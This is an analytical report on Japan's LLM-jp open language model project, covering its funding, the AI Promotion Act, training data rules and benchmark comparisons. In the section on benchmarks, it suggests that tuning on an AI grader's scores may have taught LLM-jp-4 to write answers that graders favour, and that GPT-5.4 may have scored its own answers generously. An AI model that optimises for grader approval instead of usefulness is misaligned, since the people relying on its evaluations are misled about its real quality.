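# LLM-jp in Japan's sovereign AI policy: its role, its results and how they were received

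## 2023 to 2024: the Hiroshima AI Process, the founding of LLM-jp and its first large model

LLM-jp is an open research community that trains large language models for Japanese, and its models carry the same name. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), a publicly funded institute in Tokyo that serves Japan's universities, has organised it since it began in May 2023. Two ministries paid for its first large model: the Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT), which funds universities and public research, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which supports industry. Also in May 2023, the Japanese government used its G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced international rules for organisations that develop advanced AI.

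### What training from scratch takes

A language model generates text by computing how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is, given the text so far, then selecting one and repeating. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A "13B" model has 13 billion of them. Training from scratch starts with random parameter values. During pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, the corpus, and each error shifts the parameters slightly. Tuning on example questions and answers then turns the model into an assistant. Pre-training takes between 100 and 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 processors and tuning takes between 1 and 100, according to *Collaborative Development of Foundation Models at Japanese Academia*, a talk by an NII researcher (Oda, 2025).

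Japanese training data is scarce. Oda estimated that only about one trillion tokens of open Japanese text exist, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, most of them not Japanese. Training is also expensive. Suzuki 鈴木, the Tohoku University professor who leads LLM-jp's model building, estimated the cost of training two foreign models at Google's cloud rates in a lecture on pre-training, *大規模言語モデルの事前学習* (2024). BLOOM, a 176B model from 2022, came to about $5 million, and the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, came to about $349 million. Suzuki also warned that although there is plenty of published experience with models of up to about 10 billion parameters, few organisations have trained models above 100 billion, and lessons from small models often fail at that size. Some Japanese teams avoid the expense by training a foreign model further, and sources differ on whether the result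 counts as a domestic model.

Models also differ in how much their makers publish. In *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成」について* (Kurohashi 黒橋, 2024), NII's director, Kurohashi Sadao, sorted them into three groups for a MEXT committee. Users can reach closed models such as GPT-4 only through an app or a programming interface. Open models such as Llama 2, now more often called open-weight, come with their parameters but not their training data. Fully open models also come with the training code, the corpus and the intermediate versions. According to Kurohashi, only small English models were fully open in May 2024. Researchers who cannot search a model's corpus have no good way to find out whether a false answer came from the training text.

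Sovereign AI means a country's ability to build and run AI that meets its own needs without depending on particular foreign suppliers. In 2024 Kurohashi described this as a matter of economic security, and argued that some worry would remain even if foreign firms placed their servers in Japan. By July 2026, Kurohashi 黒橋 (2026) was using the newer term "sovereign AI" in *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, which lists cooperation with sovereign AI projects abroad among NII's aims. METI's concern is more commercial. In the ministry presentation *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, Tsuruoka 鶴岡 (2025) put Japan's "digital deficit", its shortfall in trade in digital services, at 6.7 trillion yen for 2024 and warned that wholesale reliance on foreign AI could widen it.

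### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023 to discuss the opportunities and risks of generative AI. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a briefing by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, their leaders agreed on a policy framework on 30 October 2023. The framework centres on international guiding principles and a code of conduct, both for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code is voluntary and lists 11 actions in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing.

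That left the G7 without a way to see who was following the code, so in 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to devise one. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September 2024, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* on the British government's website. The finished version opened in February 2025 and drew 25 reports in its first round, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The Japanese communications ministry's notice *Launch of the “Reporting Framework” for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) named seven Japanese participants, all companies: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank.

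Neither NII nor LLM-jp appeared among the reporting organisations on the OECD's public list on 30 November 2026. The list then held about 60 reports, including several from Japanese companies that joined after the first seven. NII was not obliged to report, and a report would have proved little because the OECD does not verify submissions. The absence is a little odd for a project with transparency in its mandate, given that a preparatory school in South Korea has filed twice, but LLM-jp does publish its data and methods by other routes.

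The Hiroshima Process set voluntary rules for developers and did not fund any models, so its connection with LLM-jp is mostly one of timing and shared aims, with two documented links. First, they share a policy background. In May 2023 the government's new AI Strategy Council issued a paper on AI policy, which MEXT cited as a basis for the project it later gave to NII. MEXT's *我が国におけるＡＩ関連研究開発の取組* (2024), a white paper chapter, describes the government's work since the council's paper under three headings: international discussion and risk, the use of AI, and the capacity to develop it. Second, and more concretely, the sixth of the twelve research tasks in Kurohashi's 2024 plan for the NII centre was safety work that took the Hiroshima guiding principles into account.

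### Thirty researchers and a 13B model

LLM-jp began as a study group of about 30 specialists in natural language processing. The community's own account, *LLM-jp* (LLM-jp 2024), gives the founders' reasons. A few large organisations controlled the research and no longer disclosed how they built their strongest models. Japanese made up just 0.11% of the GPT-3 dataset, which the founders blamed for the model's weaker performance in Japanese, and they feared that models trained mainly on English would marginalise Japanese culture. They also saw an economic security risk in sending the country's intellectual assets to foreign systems. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, made a similar case in June 2023, declaring that the country must be able to develop leading AI on its own, according to *海外に後れを取る国内 AI 開発の行方* (Tanabe 田邉 2024), a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research.

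The founders responded by working together and publishing everything, including discussions and failures, for commercial and academic use. Anyone who accepted those terms could join. Membership had passed 1,500 by June 2024 and 1,900 by December.

Their first goal was to go through the whole process once, quickly. In May 2023 nobody in the model-building group had solid experience of training a model above 10 billion parameters on more than ten computing nodes. The group used mdx, a shared academic computing platform run by nine universities and two research institutes. A network fault caused data loss between processors, and when the engineers could not fix it in time, they cut the cluster from 128 processors to 96. The corpus had 270 billion tokens (130 billion Japanese, 130 billion English and 10 billion program code), close to a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

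After a trial run with a 1.3B model, training the main model took 26 days. It would have taken about 21 without several stoppages that required manual restarts, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). The group used the old GPT-2 design because existing software could convert it into a format that others could use. NII released LLM-jp-13B on 20 October 2023, ten days before the G7 leaders agreed on their code. A second version followed in April 2024 with a newer design, cleaner Japanese web text and a first set of safety examples.

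LLM-jp built its own test suite, llm-jp-eval, from existing Japanese language-processing datasets. Models that the team had tuned on the training portions of those datasets scored best, even though no test questions had leaked. This finding affects how to read every later score. The team stopped using that tuning data for the second version. It also acknowledged that the suite concentrates on conventional tasks with short answers, which differ from what people ask of a chatbot.

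### A centre for transparency and reliability

Volunteers using a shared cluster could build a model with 13 billion parameters. Kurohashi argued that they could not build one ten times larger, and that no single Japanese company could either, if the work was to include proper safety measures. He said that language models had become "big science" and that the state should pool people and computers, which would let companies compete from a higher starting point.

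MEXT had reached much the same view in its 2023 advance evaluation of the project, *生成 AI モデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発*. The officials reasoned that nobody could study how training text resurfaces in answers, or when a model invents facts, without access to the training data. They argued that an open academic model would make such research possible, and that one well-equipped centre would be more efficient than grants to scattered laboratories. The evaluation was favourable and suggested no improvements. The ministry's information committee, which handled it, was not fully independent of NII, since its chair, Aizawa Akiko, was a deputy director there.

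NII opened the Research and Development Center for Large Language Models (LLMC), headed by Kurohashi, in April 2024. MEXT's *令和5年度行政事業レビューシート* (2023), a budget review sheet, shows 4,242 million yen for NII from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023, roughly US$30 million at the time, and a request for another 2,987 million for fiscal 2024. At first, the ministry seems to have received much less than it requested. MEXT's *生成AIをはじめとするAI開発力の強化* (2025) appears to put the project's initial 2024 budget at 700 million yen, with a supplementary budget adding 4.2 billion later. LLMC employs the core staff and runs LLM-jp as the open part of its work, but it may keep some other work closed, such as joint research with companies.

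MEXT chose to judge the project by measures that include computing time secured, Japanese tokens collected, parameters in the finished model, papers published, people and institutions taking part, and technical enquiries from companies. None of these measures compares the model with foreign ones, so the centre could succeed fully under the terms of its grant and still produce a model that few people would choose to use.

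### The 172-billion-parameter model

The large model's second source of funding was GENIAC, a program that METI runs with the technology agency NEDO. GENIAC began in February 2024 and pays for computing power for Japanese developers of generative AI. NII won a place in the first round, which ran from 15 April to 15 August 2024 on Google's cloud. It planned to train a model of about 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, on 1.35 trillion tokens. An earlier trial on ABCI, a national AI supercomputer, had shown that training at this scale can cause sudden jumps in the training error, which can ruin a run.

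By the end of the term, the team had trained the model on about 400 billion tokens, some 30% of the original plan, according to NEDO's results sheet, *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要*. The team had meanwhile raised its target to 2.1 trillion tokens.

The main trouble was one wrong number. AdamW, the standard algorithm for adjusting parameters, scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, the signals that show which way to adjust. Leaving out a minor term, the step is

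η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the gradients and v a running average of their squares. The constant ε (epsilon) is there only to prevent division by zero, and does no harm while it is far smaller than √v. Suppose √v is one millionth. With ε at 10⁻⁸ the step keeps 99% of its size; with ε at 10⁻⁵ it shrinks to about 9%, and the model barely learns. The team's first run used the larger value, which also appears in Meta's technical report on Llama 2. Poor test results gave the problem away, as NII (2024) told participants at a symposium that September, and the team started again with a new setting. In its experiments the smaller value made training about three times faster.

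In a later lecture, *LLM-jp-3 and beyond*, Oda (2025) said the fault had wasted a "huge amount" of computing and delayed the whole programme, since it had also spoiled smaller models in the same series. Other Japanese organisations had made the same mistake. The 400 billion tokens probably count only the second attempt, since NII's *Release of LLM-jp-3 172B alpha1 and alpha2* made public two models from the failed run, one of which had been trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than the entire original plan. If that is right, the bad setting explains most of the shortfall, rather than a lack of computing time. Publishing the failures was consistent with the founders' promise, and NEDO listed the discovery of the setting among the project's results.

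The second run continued on computers of the Japanese firm SAKURA Internet, which NII paid for with its MEXT grant. METI's programme thus covered roughly a fifth of the finished model's pre-training, and MEXT covered the rest. The corpus contained about 592 billion Japanese tokens, 950 billion English tokens and 114 billion tokens of code. Some of the Japanese text came from websites that the National Diet Library had identified for its web archive. The team used about 400 billion of the Japanese tokens twice. Training ended on 13 December 2024, and NII released the model on 24 December, describing it as the largest in the world with both parameters and training data open to the public.

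NII's press release, *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*, reported that the new model beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on two Japanese benchmarks. It scored 0.613 to GPT-3.5's 0.590 on llm-jp-eval, LLM-jp's own test, and 0.669 to 0.653 on the leaderboard that GENIAC used. These leads were narrow, and OpenAI had superseded GPT-3.5 in 2023. LLM-jp-4 has since replaced the 172B model. Figures on the 172B model's documentation page, *llm-jp-3-172b-instruct3*, suggest that its lead came from tuning. Before tuning, it averaged 0.543 on llm-jp-eval, below GPT-3.5, and that average had hardly moved over the last 700 billion tokens of training. On a Japanese conversation test judged by GPT-4, the tuned model scored 9.56 out of 10 on humanities questions but 3.75 on mathematics.

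In its sheet, NEDO had forecast that the finished model would come close to GPT-4. The press release gave no GPT-4 score for general ability and compared the two only on safety. There, 7 of the model's 181 answers fell short, a better result than a 2023 version of GPT-4 achieved. This is weak evidence of an advantage over GPT-4, because LLM-jp had written the safety questions and tuned the model on a later edition of the same collection. The team also warned on the documentation page that it had not tuned the model to ensure safe output.

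Reactions at the time were mixed. NVIDIA, which supplied the processors, called the project the largest model development in Japan during the GENIAC term. *PLaMo-100B* (2024) reported that a smaller model from another GENIAC project beat GPT-4 on two Japanese benchmarks but had weaknesses in mathematics and coding. One of those benchmarks, Jaster, comes from the same family of datasets that had made LLM-jp's early models look better than they were. In June 2024, Tanabe thought domestic developers as a group were in a difficult position, because OpenAI was already preparing a model optimised for Japanese and foreign firms were selling systems that handled images and sound. By March 2025, Oda described a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, as LLM-jp's best, although it was smaller than the 172B model.

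The sharpest complaint concerned the licence. NII had released the smaller models in the series under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use, but gave the 172B model special terms. Users needed approval to download the untuned version, and NII's *LLM-jp-3 172B Released* noted limits on redistribution and certain uses. Oda later acknowledged that announcing such a model as "open" had drawn "negative attention". The team had no written licence policy at the time but adopted one in fiscal 2025, with Apache 2.0 as the rule for its language models.

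## 2025: the AI Promotion Act and LLM-jp's place among state-backed projects

On 26 December 2024, two days after NII released the 172B model, a government study group published a draft report on how Japan should legislate on AI. A bill went to parliament two months later, according to *AI新法を読み解く* (Fukuoka 福岡, 2025), a commentary from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi. Japan had until then relied on voluntary guidance. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September.

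### How the Act works

Most of the Act's 28 articles give instructions to the government. The official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), states the purpose as improving citizens' lives and developing the economy by promoting AI systematically. Two of the principles in Article 3 are directly relevant to domestic models. One is that Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI itself, partly for national security. The other is that AI development should be transparent, because careless or malicious work can lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement.

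The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every cabinet minister. The headquarters drafts a Basic Plan for the cabinet to approve and coordinates the ministries. The state must also issue a guideline in line with international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance or advice based on its findings. Article 12, the provision closest to LLM-jp's work, requires the state to expand large computing facilities and datasets and open them to researchers and companies.

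The duties on everyone else are light. Under Article 6, research bodies such as NII should try to develop AI, spread their results, train specialists and cooperate with government measures, while the state must respect the independence of university researchers. Article 7 sets a stricter duty for businesses, which "must cooperate", but there are no fines for refusing. One Asia Lawyers (2026) pointed out in *日本の AI 法制* that a company that does not cooperate may still receive official guidance, and cited press reports that the government might publicly name companies in some cases.

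### The guideline that LLM-jp asks its users to follow

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters approved its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* on 19 December 2025. The guideline lists ten considerations, including safety, fairness, transparency and fair competition. It sets no single standard of acceptable AI and leaves each organisation to decide what suits its size and the risks involved. Developers should manage risks throughout a system's life, guard against misuse and false output, and explain, within reasonable limits, where their training data came from. These requests also apply to research institutes that provide their models to others, as NII does.

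LLM-jp already discloses far more about its training data than the guideline calls for. Under the guideline, developers should respond as fully as they can when someone requests disclosure of training data, but if the data is a trade secret, they need only consider the request sincerely and discuss it. LLM-jp publishes most of its data without being asked.

On its download page, *Release*, LLM-jp asks people to use its models appropriately, at their own responsibility and in accordance with the guideline. This request adds little in practice because the guideline has no legal force and its section for citizens mostly covers obeying the law, checking model output and not spreading slander or disinformation. The request applies only to users, and LLM-jp does not explain on the page how it meets the guideline's requests to developers.

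### The argument over a light touch

In a one-page summary, the government defended the law on the grounds that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were anxious about it. It argued that criminal law and the rules for particular industries already covered many harms, so the new law could fill the gaps without slowing innovation. Business groups liked this approach. The Japan Association of New Economy (2025), a lobby headed by Rakuten's founder, Mikitani Hiroshi, endorsed voluntary action in its comments on the draft guideline. But it complained that the government had allowed only about a week for comments. The association asked for at least a month, arguing that a voluntary system needs industry's cooperation.

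Outright opponents of the Act are harder to find than people who expect it to get tougher. One Asia Lawyers described it as a first step toward stricter regulation. The firm noted that committees in both houses of parliament had asked the government to consider binding, risk-based rules if existing laws could not deal with new dangers. The government has since moved in that direction. In the July 2026 draft of its second Basic Plan, it promised to keep reviewing the Act because more capable AI was making the risks more complex and serious.

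A more practical objection is that voluntary rules need a body capable of checking advanced models, and Japan was still building one. In December 2025, a Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee called for the government to fundamentally strengthen the AI Safety Institute (AISI), its centre for evaluating AI. The subcommittee wanted developers around the world to commission AISI to test their most advanced models before release, which the Act does not require. This objection seems the strongest one against the law as it stands, but it applies less to LLM-jp than to the makers of frontier models, because anyone can download and test LLM-jp's models.

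### What the Basic Plan promises domestic models

The cabinet adopted the first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025. The plan acknowledges that Japan's investment in AI trails that of both the major economies and some smaller ones. One of its four policies is to strengthen the country's own capacity to develop and operate AI, from data centres and chips to models and applications. The reasons are sovereignty, national security and the digital deficit.

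For language models, the plan commits five ministries and agencies to developing and evaluating trustworthy AI that reflects Japanese culture and customs, and to expanding the supply of high-quality Japanese text. On computing, it promises more data centres, research on AI chips and a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. It sets no budget or performance target for any model. General language models come under a heading about trustworthiness, separate from "Japan's Winning Strategy", which covers robots, scientific research, drug discovery and industries where Japan is already strong.

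The plan does not mention NII, LLM-jp or the communications ministry's institute NICT, which also builds models, though it does mention a start-up centre called STATION Ai and a regional AI conference in Hokkaido. The draft of the second plan also omits NII and LLM-jp.

The plan supports "open-source and open-weight AI models". It defines open source as public software code that anyone may use and change, and open weight as public parameters. Neither definition mentions training data, so a company could release a model that counts as open under the plan while keeping its whole corpus secret, a practice that LLM-jp's founders set out to change.

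### Four backers with different aims

MEXT pays for open research. In his July 2026 report to the ministry's information committee, Kurohashi wrote that the project was meant to train AI researchers as well as build high-performing models. His centre then had 149 members, 60 of them research assistants. NII's *LLM研究開発センター(LLMC)の研究紹介* adds that other groups can use the published models and data to check findings or to build models for their own fields.

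The communications ministry backs the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), whose main asset is its text data. NICT had treated generative AI as basic research because of the legal risks and the danger of fake news, but it changed course after ChatGPT appeared. Torisawa 鳥澤 (2025), in *NICTにおける国産LLM開発の取り組み*, reported that NICT had collected 66 billion web pages, mainly Japanese, over 15 years. He estimated that they held about five times as much Japanese text as Common Crawl, a free web archive. NICT prepared up to 22.9 terabytes of cleaned text from these pages for companies and other developers. Like LLM-jp's founders, Torisawa feared for Japanese culture, and he wondered whether people would still be able to tell Japanese animation from Disney's in a few generations.

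In September 2025 the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government would support a wholly Japanese model built on this data. According to the English version, *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (The Japan News, 2025), NICT would develop the model with the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, and SAKURA Internet was expected to offer it from data centres in Japan. The communications ministry and METI would help with infrastructure, recruitment and data. The planners expected government offices and companies to use the model. One worry behind the plan was that foreign models might repeat their home country's positions. A senior politician had received an answer from the Chinese model DeepSeek that the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, belonged to China.

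NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, a report on the year to March 2026, lists models that the partnership produced with 2 billion, 8 billion and 31 billion parameters. NICT also trained its own 208-billion-parameter model from scratch, using 12 terabytes of Japanese text. It did this work on ABCI 3.0, the latest version of the national AI supercomputer, which NII used in the same year to build LLM-jp-4.

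Two public institutes were thus training separate Japanese models on the same computer, although MEXT had justified NII's centre partly by the efficiency of concentrating resources in one place. Their different aims explain some of the overlap, since NICT wants a model that answers faithfully about Japan and LLM-jp wants one that outsiders can examine. But those aims may not require two sets of large models, because a fully open model could also be trained on NICT's text if the owners of that text allowed its release.

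METI's interest is industrial. By November 2025 its GENIAC programme had accepted 53 projects over three rounds, according to *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (Akimoto 秋元, 2025), a ministry presentation. The first round, in which NII took part, was meant to build up developers' basic skills. Later rounds aimed at commercial use, with models for self-driving cars, drug discovery and customer support. Akimoto also listed transparent and internationally competitive general-purpose domestic models among the ministry's goals. LLM-jp can reasonably be called transparent, but MEXT does not judge it on international competitiveness.

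The Digital Agency is a customer for AI models because the Basic Plan puts it in charge of providing generative AI to government staff. The guideline encourages public bodies to use their purchasing to give developers a chance to demonstrate their products. The draft second plan goes further and calls for active use of domestic models in Gennai, the agency's AI service. Civil servants need a tool that is accurate, secure and easy to use. They have little reason to care whether its training corpus is public, so LLM-jp's main distinction may matter little to the agency.

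### Is LLM-jp part of a national strategy?

The Cabinet Office compiled a table of AI spending requests for fiscal 2026, based on the AI Promotion Act and the government's innovation strategy. It includes MEXT's project on the transparency and reliability of generative AI, the grant that funds NII's centre. Officials listed the project under "ensuring appropriateness" rather than research and development, alongside AISI's security work and research on disinformation. The government thus classed the project behind Japan's best-known open models more as a contribution to trustworthy AI than as an attempt to compete in building AI.

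Public computing is another documented link between LLM-jp and the state. NII trained LLM-jp-4 on ABCI 3.0 and obtained time on the machine for outside teams in a competition to improve LLM-jp models. The best team reached 92.3% on school mathematics problems, according to NII's report. All of the top three teams had used the public computing time, and NII took this as evidence that such support works. That is plausible, but the teams that asked for computing time may have been more ambitious to begin with. The National Diet Library provided a smaller link of the same kind by supplying web addresses that helped LLM-jp gather Japanese text for the 172B model. LLM-jp's reference to the guideline is a weaker link still, because LLM-jp chose to make it.

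Other connections are guesswork. The Basic Plan's passages on open models and Japanese data fit LLM-jp well, but they also fit NICT and several companies. In its report on the ABCI work, NII called its own LLM-jp-4 a highly regarded base for sovereign AI. LLM-jp and AISI both deal with safety testing and share a budget heading, but this does not confirm that they work together.

In an article for Asia Times, Atsushi Sumikawa identified three pillars of Japan's sovereign AI policy: subsidies for domestic cloud providers, ABCI 3.0 and GENIAC, all of which receive METI funding. The article did not mention LLM-jp, although the project had used GENIAC, ABCI and SAKURA Internet, one of the subsidised cloud companies. Sumikawa also noted the concern that domestic models still depend on NVIDIA's processors, which applies to every project discussed here, including LLM-jp.

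MEXT has begun to make a strategic case for work like LLM-jp's. Its *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について* (2026), a draft that officials took to a committee in June 2026, cites both the Act and the Basic Plan. The officials argued that strategic autonomy requires Japan to understand AI and lead its own research, not just use AI.

Funding does not yet reflect that argument. MEXT's budget paper of January 2026 shows 0.8 billion yen for NII's project in the regular budget for fiscal 2026, unchanged from the previous year, when the Act could not yet have affected spending. A supplementary budget added 4.7 billion yen, about 85% of the total, and relying on supplementary funds makes long-term planning harder. The government's overall AI budget rose from 196.9 billion yen to 502.7 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. Most of the new total, 387.3 billion yen, went to METI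 for models that combine text with images and other data, with a view to using them in robots. METI's allocation for these models was about 70 times NII's regular and supplementary funding combined.

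## 2026: what LLM-jp-4 makes public and how far it trails other models

NII released the first LLM-jp-4 models on 3 April 2026, using its MEXT grant. One is a dense model, which uses all of its 8.6 billion parameters for every token. The other, 32B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, which uses about 3.8 billion of its 32 billion parameters for each token. NII trained both from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as it used for the 172B model.

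### Rules for training data

According to *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), the technical report that followed in October, the team used only data, outside models and software that other people can obtain, or could rebuild from public information. The team designed this rule to satisfy Japanese copyright law and to fit the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

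The team gives every dataset one of five release levels. It can use L1 data to train public models, show extracts to users of a search system and redistribute the whole dataset. It can use L2 data for training and search but cannot redistribute it, and it can use L3 data only for training. It can use LX data only to train models for internal experiments, and it cannot use LZ data at all.

Developers often use strong AI models to select, rewrite or generate training text, and LLM-jp applies a stricter rule to such text. It excludes data made with OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, Claude or Llama, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and Meta attaches naming requirements to models trained on Llama's output. LLM-jp also checks how other groups built their datasets and rejects any that relied on an excluded model, even if the publisher offers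 the data under a permissive licence.

This ruled out FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages. Its makers had used Llama 3 to grade 450,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades, and used it to filter a much larger web collection. LLM-jp regraded the same pages with the same instructions, but used Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released under Apache 2.0. It then trained its own classifier on the new grades and ran it over all 24.5 billion documents. Running the classifier took 128 processors about a day and a half, which is little computation compared with pre-training.

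The team also rebuilt a mathematics collection, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in place of Llama 3.1. The new version was about 15% smaller than the original. Even so, of five corpus changes the team tested midway through pre-training, only adding this collection clearly raised scores on a standard Japanese and English test suite.

The LLM-jp-4 models are available under the Apache 2.0 licence. Liu and colleagues argue that custom licences create legal work for users, and that people intent on misuse would ignore a ban on it, while a vague ban might deter honest users. Their argument is convincing for models of LLM-jp-4's strength, since anyone planning misuse can already download stronger ones.

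### What stays unpublished

Almost all of the pre-training corpus is at level L1. The exceptions are a Japanese web corpus from the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics (L2) and news text from Ceek.jp (L3), which together make up about 6% of the Japanese tokens. LLM-jp also trained on ichikara-instruction, a set of hand-written Japanese questions and answers, under a special agreement with its owners. It publishes only the tuning data it has permission to redistribute. Some of the synthetic code is covered by NVIDIA's own data agreement instead of a standard open licence.

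An outsider could therefore rebuild something very close to LLM-jp-4, but not an exact copy. NII states in its report on the ABCI work that the models comply with OSAID, but in its press release it mentions only "due consideration" of the definition.

The team published how it chose its training mixture as well as the data itself. If it had sampled all its sources equally, only 3.5% of the training text would have been Japanese. The team tried 13 mixtures on a smaller model and chose one that, by the published weights, was roughly 16% Japanese in the first phase. Someone building a model for another language could start from these results, which makers of open-weight models normally keep private.

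### Praise and independent ratings

In late April, Kurohashi told a MEXT working group that the online reaction to LLM-jp-4 had been clearly positive. He said industry liked the Japanese scores, the licence, the low running costs, the transparency and the option of keeping confidential data on a company's own machines. One company, GMO Connect, had reached 93% accuracy in extracting structured data from business documents, though it had struggled with garbled output until it found the right settings.

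NII chose these comments itself, though it included some cautious ones. One user wrote that the models still needed to run normally on ordinary processors. Another, commenting on domestic models in general, warned that companies would not use a model just because it was Japanese.

Engineers who have worked on the models offer better evidence. A Hitachi team tuned an early version for mathematics in NII's competition. Hitachi (2025) praised the model's potential and reported that its performance kept rising as the team tried more techniques. The top three teams published their data and methods, according to ABCI, so others can build on their work.

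LLM-jp is not among the leaders of two independent openness indexes, though this may only mean that the raters have not assessed it. The American Olmo 3 models and the Swiss model Apertus lead Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, each with 89 points out of 100. The European Open Source AI Index lists YuLan, a Chinese university model, and Apertus first. LLM-jp is therefore not the only project of its kind. Kurohashi responds that Olmo covers only English.

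### Foreign ingredients

LLM-jp-4 is a domestic model even by the strict definition, but the team built it with a good deal of foreign technology. They trained the models on NVIDIA's H200 processors. They used the design of Meta's Llama 2 for the 8B model and Alibaba's Qwen3 for the 32B-A3B, because existing software supported both designs.

The team relied most on gpt-oss-120b. They used it to rewrite millions of practice questions and answers, to turn 2,243 hand-written mathematics problems into about 150,000, and to generate the reasoning and answers in most of the tuning data. They then used it to grade the results.

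None of this breaks LLM-jp's rules, which concern licences, not nationality. It also leaves LLM-jp less dependent on OpenAI than renting a closed model would, since OpenAI cannot take back a model that others have downloaded under Apache 2.0. But OpenAI has not published the training data for gpt-oss-120b, so a researcher who traces an error in LLM-jp-4 to an example generated by that model cannot trace it any further. Kurohashi himself argued that open-weight models offer science almost no insight, and his objection also applies to the text they generate.

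Kurohashi also questioned whether companies will keep releasing strong open models, citing Llama's changing fortunes and the departure of leading Qwen researchers in March 2026.

Some of the borrowed text contained phrases such as "I am ChatGPT", which the team tried to filter out for the next release, LLM-jp-4.1. *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応* (Akinai 春夏冬, 2026), a news article drawing on the team's technical blog, reported that after filtering, the model correctly answered 23 of 24 questions about its own identity, up from 8. But its correct answers about other AI companies fell from 17 of 18 to 9, and it more often invented answers to questions about things that do not exist, such as LLM-jp's chief executive. A gentler filter fixed these problems but made the identity answers somewhat worse. The released models used the first filter.

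### Does LLM-jp-4 surpass GPT-4o?

NII's April press release, *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026), was subtitled "Surpassing GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B on Several Standard Benchmarks". For GPT-4o, those benchmarks were the Japanese and English versions of MT-Bench, a conversation test in which another language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5.4, grades the answers. The technical report added results from two more tests with the same grader, and LLM-jp-4 scored below GPT-4o on both. AnswerCarefully covers safety, and llm-jp-instructions consists of general questions in Japanese.

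| Test (maximum score) | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese MT-Bench (10) | 7.82 | 7.29 | 8.87 |
| English MT-Bench (10) | 7.86 | 7.69 | 8.89 |
| AnswerCarefully (5) | 3.70 | 4.00 | 4.43 |
| llm-jp-instructions (5) | 3.61 | 4.07 | 4.82 |

The headline was therefore true but selective. The two tests that LLM-jp-4 lost were both in Japanese, the language it was meant to be good at.

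LLM-jp-4 also won on MT-Bench with a different grader. The company third-intelligence, which trained LLM-jp-4 further, compared the original model with several rivals, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Its *llm-jp-4-kappa-32b-a3b-v0.1* reports that the original scored 0.927 out of 1 on Japanese MT-Bench, against 0.875 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.869 for a Qwen3 model of similar size. The original also led on JEMHopQA, a set of Japanese questions that require combining several facts.

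A high mark from an AI grader is hard to interpret here because LLM-jp had used an AI grader's scores to tune its models. For each prompt, LLM-jp generated four answers, scored them with gpt-oss-120b, and trained the model to favour the best one over the worst. This may have taught LLM-jp-4 to write answers that AI graders score highly, as well as answers that people find useful. GPT-5.4 also graded its own answers, and may have scored them too generously.

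MT-Bench's questions are also too easy to show the differences between strong models. In third-intelligence's tests, LLM-jp-4 scored 98% on the mathematics questions in Japanese MT-Bench, slightly more than the Qwen3 model of similar size. But on AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, LLM-jp-4 scored 38% and the Qwen3 model scored 88%.

GPT-4o was also an old target, since NII tested the August 2024 version, which was 20 months old when LLM-jp-4 came out. By the end of April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60 points on a general index of ability and the best open-weight models scored 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). One of the favourable bloggers in Kurohashi's slides admitted to almost skipping the news because matching GPT-4o no longer sounded impressive.

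### Tests with fixed answers

Tests with known correct answers avoid the problem of using an AI grader. Liu and colleagues used these tests to compare LLM-jp-4 with open-weight models of roughly similar size, but did not include GPT-4o. On the Japanese half of llm-jp-eval, the 32B-A3B model averaged 0.605, level with Qwen3-8B at 0.608 and gpt-oss-20b at 0.604. On the English half it scored 0.650, behind Qwen3-8B at 0.714 and gpt-oss-20b at 0.704.

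The tie in Japanese may slightly overstate LLM-jp-4's ability. Its tuning data again included Jaster, from the family of datasets that inflated the scores of LLM-jp's first models. The team used only the training portions, which made up about 2% of the tuning text, so the effect is probably smaller this time.

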